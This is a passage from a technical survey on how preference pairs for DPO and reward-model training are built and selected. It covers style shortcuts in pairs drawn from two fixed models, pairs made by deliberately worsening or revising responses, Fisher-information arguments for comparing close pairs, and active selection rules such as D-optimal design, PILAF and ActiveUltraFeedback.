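If the stronger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the weaker one 30%, this probability is 75%. More data from the same two models doesn't lower it. A policy trained with DPO can use the same shortcut and reduce its loss just by writing more bullet points, much as Geng and colleagues' model did with headings.

This is also a gap in the logistic-regression argument, because the proof assumes that the difference between the teachers' mistakes is mostly unrelated to the student's own mistakes. Two models can differ in the same irrelevant way on thousands of prompts, and if the student already has a bias in that direction, training will strengthen it.

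Curci and colleagues tested the idea on preference data for a 1B version of Olmo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. The original responses came from many models, and a judge chose between them. Training on these data raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. They then rewrote all the responses with a single pair of models, marking the larger model's response as preferred, and repeated this for several pairs. Training on the rewritten data lowered the score by 0.1 points on average. One of the pairs was Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, which also supplied part of Olmo 3's data.

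The policies trained on single pairs nonetheless distinguished chosen from rejected responses more accurately than those trained on the original data, by a margin of about 27%. This suggests that they had learned an easier signal than quality. Length was a possible signal, since Qwen3 4B wrote the longer response in 82% of its pairs with Qwen3 0.6B, whereas the chosen response was longer in only 55% of the original pairs. But pairs of Olmo 2 models showed no such difference in length and still gave poor results. For two pairs of models, the researchers also trained a simple classifier on only the formatting of answers to school mathematics problems. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time for one pair and 100% for the other.

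This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not retrain with the formatting differences removed. The original data also had a judge, which may explain some of its advantage.

Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in safety training. They trained six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on response pairs for 10,000 safety-related prompts, then tested how often the models complied with harmful requests. The table shows the average results across the six models.

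| Source of the pairs | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o's response over the model's own | 54% |
| Best and worst from a pool of 11 models | 22% |
| Best and worst of the model's own | 14% |

The source of the pairs made almost no difference on general benchmarks. With GPT-4o's responses as the chosen ones, the training loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate chosen from rejected responses nearly perfectly. The researchers also tried removing possible shortcuts from a similar dataset that paired human-chosen responses with a model's own. Harmful requests succeeded 51% of the time before these changes. Matching the average length of the two responses reduced this to 49%, while removing formatting marks raised it to 60%, so the model was picking up more than length and layout.

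The result for GPT-4o may also be due to the fact that no judge checked whether GPT-4o's response was safer than the model's own. If the model had already refused a harmful request, its refusal still became the rejected response, and training may have taught it to refuse less often. A reward model selected both the pairs from the pool and the pairs from the model's own responses, so those two results are easier to compare, and the difference between them is much smaller.

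*DCRM* (2025) compares several ways of building response pairs by the kinds of differences between the two responses. The share of useful differences was lowest in pairs where one source always wins and highest in pairs from the reference model where a reward model chose the winner. Models trained on the pairs learned differences roughly in proportion to how common they were in the data.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, whose recipe also raised a 7B Olmo 2 model from 50.0 to 55.0, about as much as its standard preference data did. Student size does not explain the conflict, since Curci and colleagues also got weak results with several 7B and 8B students. However, the two studies paired different models, and some pairs may differ more in style than others.

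When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it reversed about a fifth of the labels, so the larger model no longer always won. If those reversals were unrelated to style, they would cut the accuracy of the bullet-point shortcut from 75% to about 65%. Relabelling should then have improved the student if the shortcut had been doing much harm, but on average it did not. This suggests that the shortcut did little harm with that pair of models, though it is not conclusive because GPT-4o has stylistic preferences of its own.

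### Making the shortcut less useful

One remedy is to use more models, so that no single style always wins. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their benchmark scores. For each prompt, they picked two tiers, drew a model at random from each, and preferred the response from the higher tier. Three of four students gained more from training on this data than from the average single pair. Gemma 2 2B gained 2.0 points instead of 0.8, while Mistral 7B gained almost nothing either way. All four still did much better with the original data, which had both a pool and a judge.

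Using a judge weakens the link between model and label, because a weaker model's response can win when it is better. But a judge biased toward long or heavily formatted answers will reintroduce the same shortcut. A pool of models cannot completely remove the shortcut either if the stronger models share a style, such as writing longer answers. Taking both responses from one model removes model identity as a clue but produces more near-ties.

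*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) proposes adding pairs of equally good responses. If one response has bullet points and the other does not, training on the tie can teach the policy that bullet points don't matter. Because the training budget is limited, the method selects the ties that should most reduce the policy's reliance on irrelevant features.

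## Pairing a response with a deliberately worsened or improved one

A developer can also set the label in advance by deliberately making one of the two responses worse or better, so nobody has to judge which is better. Taking every rejected response from a weaker model also sets the label in advance, but a deliberate change gives the developer more control over how the responses differ.

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the largest number in a list. A correct answer is:

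```python
def largest(numbers):
    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

### Four ways to build the pair

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, give one model the same prompt twice, once with a short note asking for a helpful response and once with a note asking for an unhelpful one. The first answer might be the function above, and the second a vague remark that Python offers many ways to do this. The first answer automatically becomes the chosen response. The two notes differ by as little as one word, so that the answers differ in little besides helpfulness. The researchers made pairs for about 40,000 conversations, trained a reward model on the pairs, and used it to tune LLaMA-7B with PPO.

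Yang and colleagues wanted to avoid the near-ties that come from sampling one prompt twice. In one of their examples, a user wants to make a damaging claim about someone. Two ordinary samples both helped the user, yet the scoring model gave one of them a 58% chance of being better, which was further from 50% than its score for most pairs. When the two responses were generated with opposite instructions, one advised against making the claim and the other encouraged it. The researchers describe this as giving up examples near the boundary between better and worse to get more accurate labels.

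A response can also be bad because it answers the wrong question. In *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), a model answers the prompt normally, then writes a closely related prompt and answers that one as well as it can. The second answer becomes the rejected response to the original prompt. Here the related prompt might ask for the position of the largest number. The resulting program would be well written but would not do what the user wanted, so a judge could not reject it for poor style alone.

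The researchers used such pairs to train Llama 3 70B as a judge and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with known winners. The model's score rose from 75.4 to 83.8 after one round of training. When they asked directly for a bad answer instead of altering the question, the score rose only to 80.7.

Inserting an error changes less of the text. If the second line of the function becomes `best = 0`, the program still works for any list containing a positive number but fails when every number is negative. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent dataset of this kind, Code-Preference-Pairs. Its makers put bugs into programs, paired the broken versions with correct ones, and removed telltale signs such as comments about the error. If such comments appeared in 60% of broken programs and in no correct ones, then by the shortcut formula in the previous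 section, a reward model could pick the right program in 80% of pairs without checking any code.

The last method improves a response instead of worsening it. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls its version CLAIR. The policy's own answer is the rejected response, and a stronger model revises it to produce the chosen one. In the paper's experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote the answers, and GPT-4-turbo made them clearer, more correct and more engaging, with instructions to copy everything that needed no correction. If the policy had written `best = 0`, the revision would restore `best = numbers[0]`, so the pair would target a mistake that the policy actually makes.

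People can also revise responses. For some Llama 3 comparisons, Meta's annotators improved the response they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by prompting the model to refine it. This process ranked the edited response first, the original chosen one second and the rejected one last. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues interpret it as an attempt to widen quality differences rather than to keep the changes small.

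Editing can also make up for a wrong choice. Suppose the annotator picked a response that was 0.5 worse than the other on the Bradley–Terry scale, then improved it by 1. The edited response is now 0.5 better than the rejected one, so the label preferring it is correct, but the ranking still wrongly puts the original chosen response above the rejected one.

### Similar wording with a clear winner

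The programs with `best = numbers[0]` and `best = 0`, like the two proofs in an earlier section, are almost identical in wording but differ greatly in quality. In a dataset of edits, a filter that removes similarly worded pairs would therefore discard some of the most reliable labels.

When a pair is made by adding a bug to a response, the original is labeled as better even if a reader would miss the bug. A dataset of such pairs can therefore contain many difficult comparisons and few wrong labels, which is rarely possible when a judge has to supply the labels.

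In practice, revisions often change more than in this example. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured how similar the two responses in each pair were in four datasets. The first column of figures gives the tokens found in both responses as a share of all tokens found in either. The second gives the number of single-character changes needed to turn one response into the other.

| Pair | Shared tokens | Character changes |
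|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 |
| Two answers from Llama | 39% | 1,258 |
| Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's own answer | 24% | 1,607 |
| Two UltraFeedback answers from other models | 18% | 1,203 |

The revisions were only slightly closer to the originals than a second sample from the same model would have been. In the paper's worked example, a user asks how relevant "a restaurant in Paris" is to a table of five restaurants. Llama's answer first says that two of them are in Paris and then that three are. The revision corrects the count but also adds a passage about the city's culinary fame. A policy trained on this pair could learn to count more carefully or to write more flowery answers.

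The researchers then trained Llama on each dataset and tested it on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama had scored 41.5% before this training. They used DPO and several alternatives, including their own APO-zero. Unlike DPO, APO-zero explicitly raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, at the best of 18 checkpoints.

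| Training pairs | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo's revision over Llama's answer | +0.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over Llama's answer | −5.0 | −1.7 |
| Better of two answers from Llama | +4.0 | +4.7 |

GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response in both of the first two rows, so the large difference between their results suggests that keeping the paired responses similar helped. The advantage of revisions over pairs of Llama's own answers is less certain. Revisions did worse under DPO, and on a later version of the benchmark the best results were close, at +6.0 for revisions and +5.4 for Llama's own pairs. Llama's own pairs also gave the larger best gain on AlpacaEval after adjusting for length (7.6 points against 5.1). Choosing the best checkpoint on the test itself makes all these gains look somewhat larger than they are.

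### When the intended order is wrong

Fixing the label in advance removes the judge's mistakes, but the supposedly worse response may not be worse. Each method can fail in its own way:

- A weak model may ignore the request to be unhelpful, while a model with thorough safety training may refuse it.
- The altered question may be too close to the original. A function that finds the largest number in "a list or tuple" also works for a list.
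- An inserted change may have no effect. Replacing `n > best` with `n >= best` looks like a bug, but the function returns the same number.
- A revision may introduce a new mistake or unnecessary detail.

If the instruction has no effect on a pair, the two responses amount to ordinary samples with a random label, which is wrong half the time. If this happens in 20% of pairs and the intended order is correct in the rest, 10% of pairs are mislabelled. In the earlier example of a policy whose responses had a quality spread of 0.5, a judge mislabelled 37% of pairs. The instruction would have to fail on about three-quarters of pairs to mislabel that many.

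Yang and colleagues had the model that wrote the responses judge each pair, then trained one policy on its labels and another on the intended labels. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained on the intended labels.

| Task | Pairs from LLaMA-7B | Pairs from LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0% | 54.6% |
| Helpfulness | 86.3% | 47.3% |
| Story outlines | 88.8% | 36.4% |

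The smaller model was much better at following opposite instructions than at judging the results. With the larger model, the two kinds of label worked about equally well for harmlessness and helpfulness, and relabelling worked better for story outlines. A capable judge may therefore correct more wrong labels than it introduces, at least on some tasks. However, these figures compare the trained policies and do not measure how many labels were wrong.

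Reward model results offer some evidence that answers to slightly altered questions are usually worse, as intended. One part of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) pairs an ordinary answer with three answers to slightly different prompts. The researchers checked the method by hand, but not every example. The top reward model overall scored the intended answer highest 98.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the intended order were often wrong, unless the reward model was relying on some clue other than quality.

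Developers also check pairs before using them, but the checks catch different problems. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues started with 32,000 prompts and kept 29,000 revised pairs, about 9% fewer. They rejected revisions that broke the required format or changed the length too much, but did not test whether the remaining revisions were better than the originals.

The check in *Self-Taught Evaluators* rejects few pairs for having the wrong order, even though the judge assesses each pair 15 times, because a pair stays if at least one verdict matches the intended order. If the judge prefers the intended loser 80% of the time, at least one of 15 independent verdicts will still favour the intended winner in 96% of cases. The procedure is mainly meant to find a reasoned verdict to train the judge on. Chen and colleagues apply a stricter rule to their training data, which include the inserted bugs. A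 large model judges each pair, and they drop the pair if the verdict contradicts the label. This removes more wrong labels, but also correct labels on pairs that the large model misjudges.

For code, a developer can run both programs on a set of tests, which would show that the change to `>=` is harmless. The tests must cover the right cases, though. A test using only positive numbers would not distinguish `best = 0` from the correct version.

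### Natural and artificial errors

A correctly labeled example may still not be useful, because deliberate mistakes may differ from those that models make naturally. Malik and colleagues examined this while building the part of RewardBench 2 that tests factual accuracy. There, a reward model must pick the one accurate response out of four. Some responses came from models answering normally, and others from models told to make subtle factual errors.

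The researchers checked the responses for accuracy rather than assuming that these instructions had worked. GPT-4o classified every response as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate response in each set of four. The researchers discarded the sets on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. This figure covers both natural and deliberate errors, so it does not measure how often the instruction to make errors failed, but it does suggest that even strong models often disagree about which response is accurate.

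Malik and colleagues then compared sets whose inaccurate responses contained only natural errors, only deliberate errors, or a mixture. The natural errors were hardest for reward models. The final benchmark still includes both kinds because natural errors alone would have left too few examples.

One explanation is that a model asked to make a mistake produces a conspicuous one, such as an invented scoring rule in an answer about cricket. A natural error is more likely to be something the model rates as plausible, and a reward model built on a similar language model may rate it as plausible too. If so, training a reward model on deliberate errors could make it better at detecting them without making it much better at detecting natural ones. This remains an inference, because the experiment tested existing reward models and did not train new ones on each kind of error.

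In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, the judge's accuracy on RewardBench's difficult chat pairs rose from 58.9% to 84.2% after five rounds of training on altered questions. Many of those pairs also use answers to altered questions. On ordinary pairs with human labels, accuracy rose much less, from 77.8% to 78.9% on MT-Bench and from 65.5% to 71.0% on HelpSteer2. Noise in the human labels may have limited these gains, since GPT-4 also reached only 79.1% on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues' reward models also did poorly on ordinary pairs when judging harmlessness, even though opposite instructions had produced clearer differences between the training responses. They agreed with human labels only 52.4% of the time when LLaMA-7B wrote the training pairs, and 55.9% when LLaMA-30B did.

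Inserted errors can still be difficult to detect. The most accurate judge in Chen and colleagues' comparison was right on only 73.1% of the chat pairs in RM-Bench, which combines inserted errors with misleading differences in style. Some of that difficulty comes from the differences in style rather than the errors.

Malik and colleagues also compared sets of four responses from the same model with sets drawn at random from a pool of models, and found no clear difference in difficulty. This is compatible with the earlier finding that same-policy pairs are often hard to judge. Two random samples from one policy may not differ in quality, but every set here contained one accurate response and three inaccurate ones.

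The result therefore counts against the claim that same-policy pairs are always harder, but they may still be near-ties more often. It also covers only how reward models judge factual accuracy, so human judges might find responses from one model harder to tell apart. Malik and colleagues deliberately took all four responses from one model for a different test, on following precise instructions such as avoiding the letter "u". This kept the responses similar in general quality, so they differed mainly in whether they followed the instruction.

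## How much one comparison can teach

Most of the methods described so far widen the quality gap between paired responses so that judges make fewer mistakes. There is also a statistical reason to narrow it: under the Bradley–Terry model, the labels most likely to be wrong also carry the most information about quality.

### The argument for close pairs

Fisher information measures how much an observation narrows down an unknown quantity. It is high when a small change in the quantity would noticeably change what we expect to observe. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) gives the example of a chess champion playing a beginner. The champion will win whether the beginner is hopeless or merely weak, so we learn little about either player from the result.

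Let $g$ be the quality gap and $p=\sigma(g)$ the probability that a judge picks the better response. The information that one label carries about the gap is

$$I(g)=\frac{(dp/dg)^2}{p(1-p)}=p(1-p)$$

The numerator measures how quickly the probability responds to the gap, and the denominator is the variance of the label. In the Bradley–Terry model, the slope $dp/dg$ equals this variance, $p(1-p)$, so the fraction simplifies to $p(1-p)$. The information falls from 0.25 at a gap of zero to 0.20 at one, 0.10 at two and 0.05 at three.

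Information from independent labels adds up, and the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. With 100 labels, the standard error is 0.2 for a tied pair and 0.47 for a pair with a gap of three. The pair with a gap of three would need about 550 labels to reach a standard error of 0.2.

Labels carry the most information when they are no better than coin tosses, because a small change in the votes then shifts the estimated gap the least. If 100 judges vote 52 to 48 instead of 50 to 50, the estimate rises by only 0.08. If they vote 97 to 3 instead of 95 to 5, it rises by 0.53, although only two votes have changed in each case. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses similar reasoning to recommend comparing responses that are relatively close in reward. Wrong labels do no harm in this calculation,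 because we estimate the size of the gap from the share of judges who pick the worse response.

The case for collecting close pairs rests on four premises:

- Apart from the gap, one pair is as useful as another.
- Judges err exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry model predicts.
- The developer can tell which pairs are close before anyone labels them.
- Measuring quality precisely is what makes the policy better.

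### Unlike responses of equal quality

A reward model does not estimate each gap separately. It describes a response by a list of numbers, called features, and in the simplest case multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If $d$ is the list of differences between two responses' features and $\theta$ the list of weights, the gap is $\theta\cdot d$. The information about the weights is

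$$p(1-p)\,d\,d^{\top}$$

For a single weight, the information from one comparison is $p(1-p)$ times the square of the difference in the corresponding feature. At a given gap, doubling the feature difference quadruples the information.

Suppose goldfish poems differ only in humour, which has a weight of one. The gap then equals the difference in humour, so two tied poems are equally funny and labelling them gives no information about the weight. The information is 0.20 at a gap of one, 0.42 at two and 0.41 at three. It peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where judges pick the better poem 92% of the time. Close pairs are therefore a poor choice when there is only one feature.

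Ties become useful once there are at least two features. Suppose craft also has a weight of one, and one poem scores two points higher on humour but two points lower on craft. The poems are tied, and labels on them help a lot in estimating how much judges value humour relative to craft. But the labels can't show whether judges value the two qualities at all, because judges who cared about neither would also split evenly. Two poems with the same humour and craft scores are also tied, but labelling them would not improve the estimates, however many labels were collected.

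*Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the same point with a case where the two best available responses have nearly the same features. Comparing them yields little information, while comparing either with a response that has different features yields more.

Two responses can have similar wording but very different features. The correct and incorrect proofs in an earlier section differ by one character, but a reward model whose features include the validity of the algebra would place them far apart. If its features don't reflect the mistake, the model will learn little from the pair, however clear the label is.

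### Labels with extra errors

Real judges also misread, lose concentration and guess. Suppose a judge chooses as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, but the recorded label then flips with probability $e$. The label names the better response with probability

$$q=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

The slope of $q$ is $(1-2e)\,p(1-p)$, so the information about the gap becomes

$$I(g)=\frac{(1-2e)^2\,p^2(1-p)^2}{q(1-q)}$$

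With no flips, this reduces to $p(1-p)$. The last column of the table uses assumed flip rates $e$ of 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02, which fall as the gap widens.

| Quality gap | No flips | 10% flipped at every gap | More flips on close pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

In the last column, a moderate gap is best. A flip rate of 30% has the same effect as guessing on 60% of pairs. That is a lot, but a judge who sees no difference between two long answers may well guess. If judges instead flip 10% of labels through general carelessness, whatever the gap, close pairs keep most of their information, while pairs with a gap of three lose about three-quarters of theirs. The argument against close pairs therefore holds only if extra errors are concentrated on those pairs.

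The flip rates in the last column are illustrative, not measured. The formula also holds $e$ fixed for small changes in the gap. If the developer knew how quickly $e$ fell as the gap widened, labels at gaps of one and two would carry more information than the table shows. The figure for ties would stay at 0.04, and a moderate gap would still be best.

There is some evidence that errors concentrate on the hardest cases. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) examines classification, where a common strategy is to label the items that the current model classifies with the least confidence. Labelers also found these items harder, so the strategy collected more wrong labels and produced worse classifiers. Choosing who labels each item, as well as which items to label, solved much of the problem.

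Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, simulated judges ranking items such as school essays. At low to moderate noise, the best rule was to compare the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes. At the highest noise levels, a rule that tried to spread out the items' estimated qualities relative to the remaining uncertainty gave better rankings. With moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with random choices made little difference. This is equivalent to flipping 15% of the outcomes, which would roughly halve the information from an evenly matched pair. The simulation therefore presumably had more comparisons than it needed.

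### Errors that favour one kind of response

Random flips make quality gaps look smaller than they are, but as long as fewer than half the labels flip, the better response still wins with enough labels. A shared bias can make the worse response win no matter how many labels are collected.

Suppose judges overrate the longer response in a pair by 0.5. If the longer response is actually 0.3 worse, it looks 0.2 better to them. The table compares these judges with judges who don't have this bias but flip 15% of their labels at random.

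| Votes on the pair | Majority wrong, biased judges | Majority wrong, random flips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 15% |
| 1,001 | Almost always | Less than 0.1% |

A reward model averages over many pairs in much the same way. It learns to reward length when trained on the biased labels, and more data only make its estimate of that reward more precise. No one can tell from the labels whether length is valuable or the judges are biased, because both would lead to the same choices. Correcting the bias requires outside information, such as answers that a program can check.

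A bias toward longer responses is most likely to reverse the majority preference when two responses are close in quality. A bias worth 0.5 can do this only when the quality gap is smaller than 0.5, as it is for 52% of pairs in the earlier example of one policy with a quality spread of 0.5. If length is unrelated to quality, the longer response is worse in half of these, so the majority would favor the worse response in 26% of all pairs, even with extra votes. With two models whose averages are 2 apart, this would happen for about 1%. Choosing tied responses that differ in many features doesn't help either, because a reward model learns most about how judges treat length from pairs that are equally good but differ in length.

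### Uncertain models and uncertain judges

A developer doesn't know the true gaps in quality between responses in advance, so they have to rely on a model's estimates. In uncertainty sampling, the developer labels the pairs for which the current reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. But a prediction of 50% can mean either that the responses are equally good or that one is better and the model can't predict which.

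*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that is learning how fast its owner wants it to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. To rule out half the possibilities with one question, the robot would ask the owner to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. The owner can't tell these speeds apart, so the answer is useless. The paper also proves that a question with two identical options fully satisfies a popular selection rule, which is to pick the question that should rule out the most possibilities.

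Their alternative subtracts the judge's uncertainty from the model's:

$$\text{information gain}=H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big)-\mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a choice between two options and ranges from zero for a certain choice to one bit for an even one. $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible gaps, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model puts all its probability on a tie, the gain is $1-1=0$. If it gives equal probability to either response being better by three, its prediction is also 50%, but a judge's answer would be fairly certain once the gap was known, so the gain is $1-0.28=0.72$ bits.

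Uncertainty sampling would rank these two pairs equally, but information gain is higher for the pair with a wide gap in an unknown direction. Fisher information cannot distinguish them because it describes small corrections to a gap already roughly known. In simulations and a user study with a real robot, Bıyık and colleagues found that questions chosen for information gain were easier to answer and led to faster learning.

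Uncertainty sampling can still work well when labels are reliable. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) trained simulated robots on preferences from a simulated teacher that could call two clips of behaviour equally good but never guessed or picked the worse clip. On a four-legged walking task with 2,000 questions, uncertainty sampling led to more ties than other rules but also to better walking. Performance often suffered with teachers that sometimes chose wrongly. *B-Pref* did not test a teacher with a consistent bias towards some irrelevant feature.

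### Choosing a set of pairs

Even a very informative pair adds little if the dataset already contains many like it. Optimal design, a branch of statistics, therefore scores a set of pairs as a whole. The most common version, D-optimal design, adds up the pairs' information matrices and picks the set whose total has the largest determinant. This determinant is large only when the labels determine every combination of weights precisely.

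In the example with humour and craft, two pairs that are both ties between a funnier poem and a better-crafted one have a combined determinant of zero, because they don't show whether judges value either quality. Replacing one of them with a pair that differs only in humour, by two points, raises the determinant to 0.42. The new pair has a wider gap and a lower label variance, but it shows whether judges value humour, which the tie does not.

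Scheid and colleagues choose all the comparisons before collecting any labels, so they cannot estimate $p$. They therefore leave out the factor $p(1-p)$ and look only at differences in features. Their assumptions limit the gap to two, which keeps the missing factor between 0.10 and 0.25. Under these assumptions, they prove a limit on how much worse the response picked by the resulting reward model can be than the best one available. In the worst case, no method can improve on this limit by more than constant and logarithmic factors.

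Shen and colleagues include $p(1-p)$, using the current reward model's predictions, and update the reward model after each batch of labels. They compared eight selection rules on helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three language models. D-optimal design and a variant that also counts past labels gave the best and most stable results. Both outperformed uncertainty sampling and the rule of comparing the responses that the model rated best and worst. The annotators were other reward models, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people's mistakes would affect the choice.

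*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compared D-optimal design with uncertainty sampling on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences. D-optimal design did well at first but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. A rule combining the two kinds of information was consistently better than either method alone. This makes sense if variety matters most while the reward model knows little, and how close its predicted rewards are becomes useful only once they are fairly accurate.

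### PILAF

These methods choose from existing responses. Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, instead change how the policy generates responses. They also find that the information in a comparison depends on the variance of its label and on how much the two responses differ, and infer that annotators should compare responses that are similar in quality but otherwise different.

PILAF uses two tilted versions of the current policy $\pi_\theta$:

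$$\pi^{+}\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{\,r_\theta},\qquad \pi^{-}\propto\pi_\theta\,e^{-r_\theta},\qquad r_\theta=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, a response that training has made 1,000 times more likely has an implicit reward $r_\theta$ of 0.69. Before rescaling, the tilted version $\pi^{+}$ gives this response twice the policy's probability, and the tilted version $\pi^{-}$ gives it half. The developer draws one response from each tilted version for half of the prompts, and draws both responses from the ordinary policy for the rest.

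Multiplying out the probabilities in the theoretical version, which also weights the prompts, gives each pair a boost proportional to $1/\big(p(1-p)\big)$, where $p$ comes from the difference in implicit rewards. The boost is therefore smallest for tied pairs. A pair with a difference of three gets 5.5 times as much, which exactly offsets the lower information in its label. The practical effect may be small. If implicit rewards matched true quality and had a spread of 0.5, the averages of the two tilted versions would be 0.5 apart, and 42% of their pairs would be near-ties, compared with 52% for the ordinary policy.

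Feng and colleagues prove that with this sampling, a DPO update moves the policy in nearly the direction that most improves its true objective, which is quality minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model. They also prove that the estimates are most precise where errors would most reduce that objective. Both proofs assume that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The researchers tested PILAF on Llama 3.1 8B, with a reward model in place of human judges. The table shows results after the second round of iterative DPO and after online DPO, which collects new labels at every training step. The overall score is the reward minus a tenth of the distance from the reference model, and a higher (less negative) score is better.

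| Source of the pair | Iterative: reward | Iterative: distance | Iterative: overall | Online: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of eight by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One sample from the policy, one from the reference model | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

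In the iterative test, PILAF reached the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Generating a pair takes about 1.5 times as much compute as ordinary sampling, but the labelling cost is the same. The same reward model labelled the pairs, under the Bradley–Terry model, and scored the results, so the test left out labelling errors from carelessness or bias, which could change which pairs are best.

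### ActiveUltraFeedback

The remaining premise is that precise estimates of quality lead to a better policy. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) tested several selection rules on a wide range of responses. Thirty models answered each prompt, and a group of small reward models estimated each answer's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A rule then picked two answers, and a large language model scored them from one to five to decide the winner. The reward models learned from the new labels before the next batch.

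The rules had different aims:

- InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is most uncertain because of a lack of data.
- DTS and MaxMinLCB look for the best answers and often end up comparing two strong ones.
- DRTS and DeltaUCB, the researchers' own rules, look for pairs that could have a large quality gap. DRTS draws a plausible score for each answer at random and takes the highest, then draws again and takes the lowest. DeltaUCB picks the pair in which one answer's most optimistic win probability over the other is highest.

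The researchers compared these with simpler rules, including MaxMin, which scores all 30 answers and takes the best and worst, and DeltaQwen, which always prefers Qwen3 32B's answer to Qwen3 0.6B's. They trained an 8B Tulu 3 model with DPO on each dataset, and separately trained a reward model. The table shows gains in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for DPO and measured on RewardBench 2 for the reward model.

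| Rule | Average score margin | Gain with DPO | Gain for reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMinLCB | 0.2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DTS | 0.3 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| InfoMax | 0.5 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Random | 1.0 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DeltaUCB | 2.6 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| MaxMin | 3.3 | 11.1 | 31.8 |

For DPO, the rules that favoured distant pairs gave clearly better results. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB worked better than training on 60,000 random pairs. AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the difference, but without it DRTS still gained 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random pairs and 1.9 for DTS.

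The advantage is much less certain for reward models. When Melikidze and colleagues repeated the process with five random seeds, DRTS gained an average of 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the single run with random pairs. InfoMax also did about as well as random selection, despite its narrow margins. This is roughly consistent with the idea that informative pairs help a model measure quality without necessarily helping a policy improve. The results also depend on the training method, since random pairs and DTS did much better with two alternatives to DPO when data was plentiful.

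These results do not refute the argument for comparing responses that are close in quality but differ in their features. DTS and MaxMinLCB were designed to find the best answers rather than the most informative comparisons, and many of their pairs probably contained two answers better than anything the student could write. Geng and colleagues found that such pairs could make a student worse. InfoMax mostly selected answers from small, erratic models because the quality of those answers was hardest to predict, so even the preferred answers in its pairs averaged only 3.7 out of five. None of the rules targeted ties between answers with very different features, as D-optimal design can.

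The rules also had a wide pool to choose from. DRTS worked nearly as well with only the five largest and five smallest models as with all 30, but much less well with only the 15 largest. Selection had far less effect in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, where every response came from the policy itself. The selection rule there took about 20 times as long per update as random choice. Its one clear benefit was with Gemma 2B on harmlessness prompts, where some runs with random pairs badly damaged the model's general abilities but none of the runs with selected pairs did.

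## What a model learns from comparing its own outputs

Developers often sample both responses from the policy, even though this produces near-ties, because preference tuning is meant to change that policy's outputs. A mistake the policy tends to make will appear in its own samples but may be missing from responses from other sources.

### Penalizing a mistake the policy never makes

Suppose the policy is asked to write the function from an earlier section, which should return the largest number in a list. It almost always loops through the list, and 40% of the time it mistakenly starts with `best = 0`. The developer buys pairs written by another model, which sorts the list and sometimes returns the wrong end. The chosen program returns `sorted(numbers)[-1]` and the rejected one returns `sorted(numbers)[0]`. The policy would write each of these about once in a million attempts.

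Suppose DPO makes the chosen program 1,000 times likelier and the rejected one 1,000 times less likely. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the DPO margin is 1.38 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. But the policy still writes the chosen program only once in a thousand attempts. If the policy's two loops keep their 60:40 ratio, its success rate rises from 60% to 60.04%.

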